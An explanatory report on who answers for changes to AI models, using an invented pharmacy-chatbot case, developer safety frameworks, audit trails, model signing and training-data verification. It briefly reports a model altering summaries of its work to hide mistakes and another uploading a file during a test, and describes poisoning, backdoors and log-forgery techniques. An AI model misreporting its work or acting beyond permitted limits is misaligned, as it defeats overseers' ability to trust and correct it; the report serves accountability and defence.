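OpenAI wrote that "we" had decided to release the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, while xAI blamed one of Grok's instructions on a single employee. Someone can be responsible for a change by doing the work (such as writing a training example or editing a prompt), approving it, answering for the result (explaining what happened and making sure it gets fixed), or paying for any harm. In AI development, different people usually have these responsibilities, and they often work for different companies.

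### A pharmacy assistant and 20,000 training examples

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot for customers of a pharmacy chain. It wants shorter, friendlier answers, so it buys 20,000 fine-tuning examples from a contractor, each a question with a good answer. The contractor writes 15,000 of them and passes the other 5,000 to a subcontractor without telling the company. Some of the subcontractor's writers secretly use another chatbot.

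The subcontractor's share includes all 400 examples about taking cold remedies with painkillers. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a good answer warns that someone who already takes paracetamol tablets can exceed the safe dose without noticing. The warning is missing from 150 answers and comes in the last sentence of the other 250.

The company's data team checks 200 of the 20,000 examples at random. The sample has a 78% chance of including at least one answer with no warning, but the checkers review spelling and tone, so they accept the delivery. An engineer then tells an AI agent to remove duplicates and cut every answer to 80 words. The warning was the last sentence of the 250 answers that had one, and the agent cuts it, so none of the 400 answers has a warning.

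After fine-tuning, the evaluation team tests the model on 1,000 questions, and its score rises from 88% to 90%. Only four of the questions concern combined medicines. The model gets all four wrong, but this lowers its score by only 0.4 percentage points, and gains on other questions hide the loss. The release manager sees a better score and approves the update. In the same week, the product team deletes the line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to remind customers to check labels, because the team finds the line repetitive.

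The chatbot then tells several customers that they can safely add a cold remedy to their usual tablets. A pharmacist complains, and the support team files the complaint as an ordinary wrong answer. An engineer restores the old model nine days later.

Everyone involved has a defence. The subcontractor filled its order, which didn't mention warnings, and the contractor delivered fluent examples on time. The data team checked its sample before the agent edited the file. The engineer asked for shorter answers and got them. The evaluators ran the agreed test, and the release manager relied on their result.

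Experiments could show how the possible causes combined. The subcontractor's omissions, the agent's cuts and the deleted line in the prompt could each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The company can change the prompt without retraining the model, but it would have to train three more models to cover the combinations of data. If it did so and found that the chatbot omitted the warning only when all three changes were present, then undoing any one of them would have prevented the harm, and each group could fairly blame the other two. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in the same way, saying that each change had looked useful alone.

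No experiment can show who ought to have noticed. The company has to settle that before the release by giving each task to someone.

| Task | Who answers for it | What they do in this case | What happens if nobody has the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acceptance | Head of data | Accepts the final file, after the agent's edits | The contractor answers for its delivery, but nobody answers for the edited file |
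| Training | Lead training engineer | Confirms that the run used the accepted file | Nobody knows whether the model learned from the approved data |
| Evaluation | Head of evaluation, who doesn't report to the training team | Adds tests for the dangers of this update, such as combined medicines | The update passes an old test that barely covers the new danger |
| Release | Release owner | Judges the new weights and the new prompt together | Each part has an approval, but the combination has none |
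| Monitoring | Head of customer support | Sends complaints about medical advice to the release owner the same day | Complaints pile up as unrelated mistakes |
| Rollback | Engineer on call | Restores the old version without waiting for permission | Staff know about the fault but wait for someone senior |

The contractor doesn't appear in the table. It answers to the company for what it delivered, but it never sees the finished model and can't stop the release.

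### Who answers for the AI agent?

An AI agent may do part of the work on a change, and a company could even let it approve changes, but it can't answer for the result. Accountability gives people a reason to take care because they could lose a job, money or their reputation. An agent has none of these to lose, and although retraining or replacing it may fix the fault, doing so has no consequences for whoever should have prevented it.

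An agent's explanation of what it did is also unreliable evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had altered summaries of its work during training to cover up mistakes. Joanna Chen, security chief at the password company Dashlane, said in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that when things go wrong, "no AI agent is going to be held accountable". She advised companies to work out which person will be held accountable.

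The person who gave the agent its task and permissions is the obvious choice, provided that person had a realistic chance of checking the work. Reading 20,000 edited answers at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, but the pharmacy company's engineer could have had an ordinary program list every sentence the agent deleted, then searched the list for words such as "check" and "avoid". If a manager gives one engineer ten agents and a deadline of tomorrow, the manager should answer for the missed check.

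### One owner for each release

In the pharmacy case, nobody looked at the shortened data and the shortened prompt together. A single named owner has a reason to check both, because they can't later say the combination was somebody else's concern. Staff with doubts also know whom to tell, and the support team knows where to send a worrying complaint. A committee can bring more knowledge to the decision, but each member can assume that another has read the evaluation.

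One objection to naming an owner is that this person may become a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A release manager who has two days to review an update that the chief executive has already announced is in a similar position. xAI blamed an employee for Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, although the company's controls had let the change through.

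The objection is a good reason to give the owner more power, but not to do without an owner. The owner needs access to the data and test results, enough time to study them, and written authority to delay the release. If someone more senior overrules the owner, the record should name that person as the decision-maker, and they should answer for the decision from then on. It is harder to decide how senior the owner should be. A chief executive can stop a release but won't have read the training examples, while the engineer who has read them may not dare to delay a launch. For routine updates, the best compromise is probably a senior product or safety manager with a direct line to the chief executive.

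### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Large AI developers have published frameworks for assessing dangerous capabilities before a release. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision under the policy with the chief executive. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, in which it estimates the risks from all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

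Some of the 2026 changes concern the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors but has no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The trust can use these powers to examine management's judgement, but not to veto a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The document refers readers to the company's older Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. In the April 2025 version of that framework, the chief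 executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* described a similar chain of command in the first version, in which the chief executive could override the advisory group and the board could overrule the chief executive.

Under the stricter rule in the first version, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The current governance framework relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may lead to better decisions, because a single score can mislead. But outsiders will find a judgement harder to check than compliance with a fixed rule, because they need to know who made the judgement and on what evidence.

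Responsibilities can also disappear in a reorganisation. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Any company that dissolves or merges a safety team should publish who has taken over each of its duties.

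The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, is above the executives. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the non-profit kept full control over safety and security decisions and must therefore answer for the Hugging Face attack. The governance framework is consistent with part of this claim, since a committee of the foundation's board oversees material changes to the framework, but the framework gives that committee no role in approving individual releases.

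The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written safety case when a model reaches one of several critical capability levels. The company's governance bodies, rather than a named officer, judge whether the case is good enough to release the model.

### How large a change needs a new evaluation?

Earlier frameworks set numerical thresholds for re-evaluating models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic had previously set the interval at three months, and acknowledged that it had once finished its evaluations three days late. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of fine-tuning.

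A change like the pharmacy company's is too small to reach a threshold based on computing power. If the company's 20,000 examples average 300 tokens, they contain 6 million tokens, about a millionth of the text on which the Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3. The six-month interval would eventually lead to an assessment, but long after customers had received the bad advice.

OpenAI now uses descriptions instead of numbers. Its governance framework calls for updating a model's safety report if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When it releases an updated model, it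 may, but doesn't have to, run a lighter evaluation to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework similarly refers to meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

The word "material" covers small changes with large effects, which a threshold based on computing power misses. However, someone has to suspect that a change is material before testing it, and staff who shorten a chatbot's answers may see no reason to suspect that.

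These frameworks deal with catastrophes, so even a very sensitive threshold wouldn't have helped the pharmacy's customers. OpenAI's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its measure of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Bad advice about cold remedies isn't in any of these categories. For ordinary changes in behaviour, companies decide on release using internal procedures that they mostly keep private.

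### How staff can object or report an incident

A company can record dissent in the release decision, where the owner can list who objected and why, and in a separate channel for staff who think the company has broken its rules. Published policies cover the separate channel in much more detail.

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on such reports and on retaliation. It added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats retaliation as misconduct and lets staff raise concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, but it doesn't require the company to attach any objections. With such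 a requirement, the doubts of the testers who found the new GPT-4o slightly off could have been on file when OpenAI approved the release.

The policy on raising concerns treats contractors' staff differently. They should first tell their own employer, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency, and the employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A writer who notices that colleagues are using a chatbot to produce training examples is therefore expected to tell the firm that would lose money if its customer found out. The rule makes sense for a dispute over working hours, but a developer that wants to hear about bad data should let suppliers' staff report it directly.

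In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for incidents in which a model behaves contrary to its goals, instructions or safety constraints, which the company calls misalignment. It announced the process on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with its first six reports. It works as follows:

1. Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident and ask the company to consider publishing it.
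2. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what is still uncertain and whether anyone outside the company needs a private warning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior leaders of these teams decide whether a case needs further investigation.
3. The case goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

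These targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. One of the first six reports concerned a model that uploaded a file to the internet during a test in October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. But the process begins when an employee flags an incident, which may be long after it happened.

The incidents with no reporting timetable matter most to outsiders. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). There are good reasons for delay in such cases, such as an unfixed software flaw that other attackers could exploit. Outlook India quotes OpenAI as intending to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. That promise would be easier to check if the notice had a fixed deadline and OpenAI explained any extension afterwards.

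An employee who flags an incident can't make OpenAI publish it, because the company both investigates the incident and decides whether to disclose it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". The process deals with models that depart from their instructions, so if an employee secretly changes a system prompt and the model obeys it, the case may not count as misalignment. Staff would then need to report it as a security incident or as misconduct.

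### How banks manage their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate whether borrowers will repay their loans, and US regulators first issued broad guidance on managing them in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew several related texts, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

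Under the guidance, banks should identify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring, and keep an inventory of their models. Its most useful idea for AI developers is "effective challenge", which means that experts critically examine a model and get problems fixed. The experts need enough knowledge to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to bring about a change. OpenAI's testers knew enough to sense that something was wrong with GPT-4o but lacked the influence to stop its release. A release manager who reads only a summary score can stop a release but doesn't know enough about the model to judge when to do so.

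Banks normally test, or validate, a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the guidance suggests telling the people affected about the model's limits and restricting or closely monitoring its use. An AI developer could similarly make an emergency prompt edit at once, but set an expiry date for it and review it fully afterwards.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank that deploys a chatbot has to work out its own controls. AI developers can borrow the guidance's ideas, but it contains no evidence that they work for language models.

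### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device usually has to apply for approval again. This requirement suits a scanner better than a model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first applies for approval, and can then make them without a new application as long as it keeps to the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

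The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update. It also states the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

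If the pharmacy company had adopted such a plan voluntarily, the description might have allowed it to retrain the chatbot on new examples to make its answers shorter. The protocol could have required the retrained chatbot to answer 300 test questions about combined medicines without omitting a warning. A model that passes this test probably omits the warning less than 1% of the time. The impact assessment would have covered what shorter answers might leave out, and whether a shorter system prompt would make this worse, a question nobody asked in the invented case.

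Plans of this kind work best for products with a narrow purpose. The maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans can define a good result and measure it. The developer of a general chatbot can't list everything people use it for, so the plan would either cover a few dangerous subjects or be too vague to restrict anything. A plan also doesn't prevent changes that nobody proposed, such as poisoned examples or a fault in the serving software, though the tests it requires may catch some.

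### What a contract with a data supplier should cover

Contracts between AI developers and their data suppliers are rarely public. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for companies that buy AI products, warns that vendors' contracts may not mention cooperation with an investigation and that clauses written for ordinary data breaches may not fit a poisoned model. Contracts for training data could easily have the same gaps.

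An origin warranty is a promise about where the data came from. The pharmacy company could have required its contractor to state who wrote each example and whether the writer used a chatbot. The certificate that the security agencies recommend is weaker because it covers only known problems, so suppliers have a reason not to look for others.

Control of subcontracting means the supplier must get the customer's permission before passing work on and impose the same terms on any subcontractor. Without this control, the pharmacy company has no contract with the firm whose writers left out the warnings, so it may be unable to question them or inspect their work.

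An incident notice clause requires the supplier to report problems within a set time. The Legal 500 article notes that US breach-notification laws generally apply when someone gains access to personal information, which may not happen when an attacker poisons a model. If a contract defines an incident the same way, a supplier that finds an intruder has rewritten 500 examples could have no duty to tell its customer. The definition should therefore include any unauthorised change to the data and any undisclosed use of subcontractors or AI tools.

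Access for audits and forensics lets the customer inspect the supplier's procedures routinely, and its logs, accounts and original files after an incident. The customer needs both, because an annual audit won't show who edited a particular file. Suppliers with several customers will resist giving one of them access to systems that hold the others' data. The usual compromise is an outside investigator, acceptable to both sides, who reports only what concerns the customer. Customers of Mercor, the data supplier that intruders breached in 2026, would have needed such access to learn whether anyone had altered their data.

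The retention period is how long the supplier keeps drafts, account logs and the identity of each writer. The Legal 500 article notes that a company may discover poisoned data only weeks or months after it entered the model. If the supplier deletes its logs after 90 days and the bad behaviour appears after six months, the right to inspect them is worthless. A sensible minimum is the time any model trained on the data remains in use, plus some time for late complaints.

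An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses, usually up to a limit. Suppose the pharmacy company paid the contractor $15 per example, or $300,000 in total, and the contract limits the contractor's liability to that total. If refunds, compensation and repairs cost $2 million, the company loses $1.7 million even if the contractor pays in full. It may recover nothing if the contractor is bankrupt or can show that the AI agent's cuts caused the harm.

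Even an unlimited indemnity would only shift the cost. The people who took too much paracetamol had no contract with the data supplier and couldn't inspect its work. The supplier couldn't have tested the finished chatbot, because it never saw the system prompt or the edited file. Only the company could have tested the whole system and held back the release. Similarly, under the bank guidance, a bank should understand a bought-in model, validate it and monitor its results even if the vendor withholds its code and data.

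Indemnities can make checking less likely. A company that expects its supplier to pay for mistakes has less reason to pay to find them. A supplier whose liability stops at $300,000 also has little reason to prevent a $2 million loss. The company can reduce this problem by holding back part of the payment until the data passes the company's own tests. It should test both the original delivery and the edited file so it can tell the supplier's mistakes from its own.

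## What does an audit trail of model changes record, and what can it prove?

The pharmacy company can tell its contractor's mistakes from its own only if it kept the training data from before and after the AI agent's edits. Those files belong in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of changes, approvals and tests that lets someone reconstruct a change later. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log every filter and transformation they apply to their data and, for each deployment, who approved it, what testing took place and how the model was meant to behave.

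### A complete record of one update

The table shows the record the pharmacy company should have kept. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Head of product, 2 February: shorter, friendlier answers, no other change intended |
| Weights | Old 7d20, new b94e |
| Data as delivered | Manifest 3fa1: 20,000 numbered examples from the contractor in four batches of 5,000, with a writer number for each |
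| Data check | Data team, 20 February: read 200 delivered examples for spelling and tone |
| Data edit | AI agent (model version and full instructions attached), 24 February, on the orders of a training engineer: found no duplicates, cut answers to 80 words. Nobody reviewed the result |
| Data as used | Manifest c652: 20,000 examples |
| Training | Code 5e07, settings 91bd, started from weights 7d20 |
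| System prompt | Old 22c8, new e41f: product team deleted the reminder to check labels |
| Filters and serving software | 0a93, unchanged |
| Evaluation | 1,000 questions: 88% before, 90% after. Combined medicines: 4 of 4 before, 0 of 4 after |
| Approval | Release manager, 6 March, for the weights. Product manager, 6 March, for the prompt |
| Rollout | Weights 9 March, 10:00. Prompt 10 March, 15:00 |
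| Server checks | Daily: weights matched b94e until the rollback |
| Rollback | Target: weights 7d20 with prompt 22c8. Weights restored 20 March, 09:15 |

The company also has to keep the files themselves, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

Suppose the pharmacist's complaint concerned an answer given on 11 March. The chatbot was then running weights b94e with prompt e41f, and the daily checks show that nobody had swapped the weights after their approval. The filters and serving software had not changed. That leaves the new training data and the new prompt as possible causes. The first subject to examine is combined medicines, because the model had gone from four correct answers on it to none in the evaluations.

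An investigator searches the edited training file for cold remedies and painkillers and finds 400 examples, none with a warning. All are numbered above 15,000, so they came in the contractor's fourth batch. In the file as delivered, 250 of the 400 have a warning. The contractor therefore supplied 150 examples without warnings, and the company's own agent removed the warnings from the other 250. If the company had kept only the edited file, it would probably have blamed the contractor for all 400.

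The investigator can't trace the problem past the fourth batch using the company's record alone. The contractor never mentioned its subcontractor, so someone has to compare the writer numbers with the contractor's account records. The table doesn't show that some writers used a chatbot. The record also doesn't show how much of the harm came from the data and how much from the deleted line in the prompt, but it preserves the exact files the company would need to find out by experiment.

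### How linked hashes expose an altered entry

After the complaint, the training engineer might be tempted to add a review that never took place. Linking the entries makes such an alteration visible. The log program computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(text of entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ the hash of entry *n*. Three entries from the pharmacy company's log might look like this:

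| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February: agent shortens answers, nobody reviews them | none | 51ae |
| 2 | 6 March: release manager approves weights b94e | 51ae | c70b |
| 3 | 9 March: weights b94e go live | c70b | 2f94 |

If the engineer changes "nobody reviews them" to "data team reviews them", the hash of the first entry changes to, for example, 8d33. The second entry still contains the old hash, 51ae, so anyone who recomputes the hashes sees that the first entry has changed. The engineer could put 8d33 into the second entry, but that would change the second entry's hash and break its link with the third. If the engineer repairs that link too, the three entries agree again, but the last hash is no longer 2f94.

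A person who wrote down 2f94 on 9 March can therefore expose the forgery, but the repaired log alone doesn't reveal it. Digital signatures make the repair harder. If the release manager signed the second entry with a private key, the engineer can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. But an administrator who controls both the log and everyone's keys can rewrite and re-sign all three entries, and the result will pass every internal check.

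The usual protection is to send the latest hash regularly to a separate party, such as an auditor or a public log, which adds it to a list and never deletes anything. To rewrite entries undetected, the administrator then has to do it before the hash leaves the company, or get the outside party to cooperate. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends doing the same with the hashes of training datasets before training starts.

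None of this stops people from lying in the original entry or leaving a change out of the log. A company can reduce omissions by having its servers refuse any weights or prompt without a signed approval in the log, but this won't stop an administrator who can switch off the check. A dishonest log keeper could also show the auditor and a regulator different versions of the log, which they would discover only by comparing the hashes they had received.

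Attestations extend the protection from single entries to the steps between them. An attestation is a signed statement of which inputs a step used and which outputs it produced. The agent's attestation would list manifest 3fa1 as input and c652 as output, and the training program's would list c652 as an input and b94e as the output. If the training attestation instead listed a dataset with hash d118, somebody must have altered or replaced the file between the two steps.

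### Tools for signing models

Several free tools do parts of this work. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool creates a signed manifest of all the files in a model's folder. The signer can use a company's own keys or Sigstore, which ties a short-lived key to an identity the signer already has, such as an email address. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, which a company can watch for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise. This would help it catch an employee who signed a doctored model.

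Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Signature verification* gives the commands for checking the signatures. Outsiders can test these claims by running the checks, but the number of users who do so is unknown.

The companies that run models often don't check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on a company's servers. In the usual set-up, each new server downloads the model from a web address or storage folder and starts it without verifying anything. If an intruder has replaced the file at that address, the server runs the replacement. Red Hat distributes an add-on that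 checks signatures, but it has to be configured for the right servers and doesn't cover the download itself. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads lengthens the delivery by less than 0.1%, whereas a separate check afterwards can lengthen it by 53%. Speed is therefore not a good reason to skip the check, but his proposal to build it into KServe was still under review in July 2026.

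The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and auxiliary files that publishers often leave out when they sign the weights. Signing the complete release and checking it before use stops that attack. In the pharmacy case, a signature on the weights alone would not have revealed that a line had been deleted from the system prompt.

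Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the signed file. The copy, often made by a third party, stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The converter can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it, and a dishonest converter could sign a version with a backdoor. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the results bit for bit. By comparison, over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass such a test.

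The zero is partly due to the file format, which has no field for the software environment used for the conversion. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and precise recipe for four of the collections, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly. Exact agreement matters because a looser test can miss tampering. When the researchers allowed for the small differences between honest conversions, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and the test completely missed a carefully targeted edit.

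### Records of how a model was made

Other tools record the production process. in-toto is a format for signed statements about each step in making software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format for the final assembly, or build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of an SLSA record, which include who or what carried out the build, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of all components. in-toto and SLSA come from ordinary software development, but a training run also fits the format because it turns inputs into an output. The developer has to decide which of the run's many steps to record.

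A bill of materials is a list of components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can list a model's datasets, software and parent models. A company that learned of a poisoned dataset could search these lists for every model trained on it. However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list covers only contents. It doesn't record which AI model made a particular change, in which work session, or whether a person reviewed it. For the pharmacy chatbot, the list would name the contractor's dataset but omit the agent's edit.

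A model registry is a company's internal catalogue of model versions, usually with their test results and a label such as "trial" or "in production". It is often the natural place to keep a change record. But an administrator can move the "in production" label to another file, so servers should request a model by its hash rather than its label.

Hardware attestation could help guard against an administrator who signs false statements. A chip signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, using a key that the administrator can't extract. Kliukovkin mentions a research system called Atlas that combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole lifecycle. There is little public evidence that developers record the training of large models this way.

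Adoption figures for ordinary software suggest that the other tools may spread slowly too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes to software code and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of those signatures belonged to the family that includes Sigstore's, though this understates Sigstore's use because developers also sign finished packages with it. The evidence on AI bills of materials is mostly single examples. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* calls the machine-readable descriptions of its Granite 4.0 models a "first step" towards a full bill of materials. According to Liu and Tsai, a proposed internet standard for recording a model's life cycle, including conversions such as quantisation, is still an individual's draft.

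Even with complete adoption, signatures and attestations would not show that the training data was clean. A signature proves that a file is the one somebody approved, and an attestation proves, at best, that a step took place as described. Every file in the pharmacy company's record could have had a valid signature, and the chatbot would still have left out the warning. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly argues that none of these records should automatically count as proof that a system is safe or that a person with the proper authority approved it.

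### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer might also lie about which data it used. It could log a clean dataset, with valid hashes and signatures, but train the model on a different one. Researchers have tried to find ways for an outsider to check whether particular data produced particular weights.

Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. The developer keeps the training data, saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which examples it used between checkpoints. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks whether each result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't demand an exact match, because computers round numbers after every operation and different machines add them in different orders. On a machine that keeps three significant digits,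 for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is rounded up to 1,010.

Attackers can exploit the tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the attacker starts with the finished weights, invents the earlier checkpoints, and slightly changes the training examples so that each checkpoint appears to lead to the next. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), such false proofs take few resources to produce, and later work found systemic weaknesses in the method. False proofs also undermine the method's use as evidence of which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two different records both pass for the same model, the verifier has to conclude that the developer both did and did not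 train on certain examples.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should catch a developer who lies about the data even if the lie takes more computing than the training did. Their first defence derives the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

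Their second defence relies on models remembering recent training text slightly better than other text. The verifier measures this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

memory(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used *d* between two checkpoints, the memory score should jump at the second one. This pattern held in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in public models with up to a billion. Checking 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. The test exposed invented checkpoints and could detect when a developer secretly left out even a small part of the claimed data.

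It can't detect extra data that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't have those examples to test. To find such data, the verifier has to retrain suspicious intervals. In one experiment, the team secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of 18 intervals, and the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount. But each interval contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates the training data as it goes.

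### Replaying every step

Gensyn, a company that develops technology for distributed AI training, removed the need for tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software fixes the order of every addition and the source of every random number, so a laptop and a cluster of graphics processors produce identical results. The team published the pretraining data, a hash for each training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step and compare the hash.

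At the batch size used for most of the run, 400 billion tokens take about 85,000 steps. If Gensyn had secretly added 250 documents in 250 different steps, volunteers who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that didn't match. If all 250 documents were in a single step, the chance would be 1%. Volunteers would be certain to find a mismatch only if together they repeated every step.

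Donaghy and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of ordinary optimised training. That comparison leaves out the hashing that makes the audit possible, and with hashing on, their figures give a slowdown of 6.7 times on the full cluster. Their version also saves time by using less precise numbers than the ordinary one. Training Olmo 3's larger model would cost about $2.8 million at $2 per processor-hour, so even a fivefold cost would add about $11 million. The slowdown and limited resources also led Gensyn to use a tenth as much data as the Allen Institute had used for a model of similar size, and Open-1B scores lower on standard tests.

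An audit of Open-1B covers only pretraining, and auditors must rely on Gensyn's proprietary software for the calculations. The audit would expose undeclared data, including any secretly added to create a backdoor, but not poison in the published dataset, because every step would still match. Auditors would have to find that poison by reading and testing the data, and they would face the same difficulties as filters do.

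Most commercial developers can't publish their data. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle let them prove a statement about the data without revealing it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 85,000 steps would take well over two years, and each training step of a large language model requires far more computation.

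Liang and colleagues therefore prove only that a particular set of weights produced a given test score. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer returns the model's score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, though the researchers timed them separately rather than as one complete proof. With this method, an auditor could test the pharmacy chatbot on combined medicines without seeing its weights. The proof contains no information about the training data, and the auditor would miss a backdoor unless the questions happened to include its trigger.

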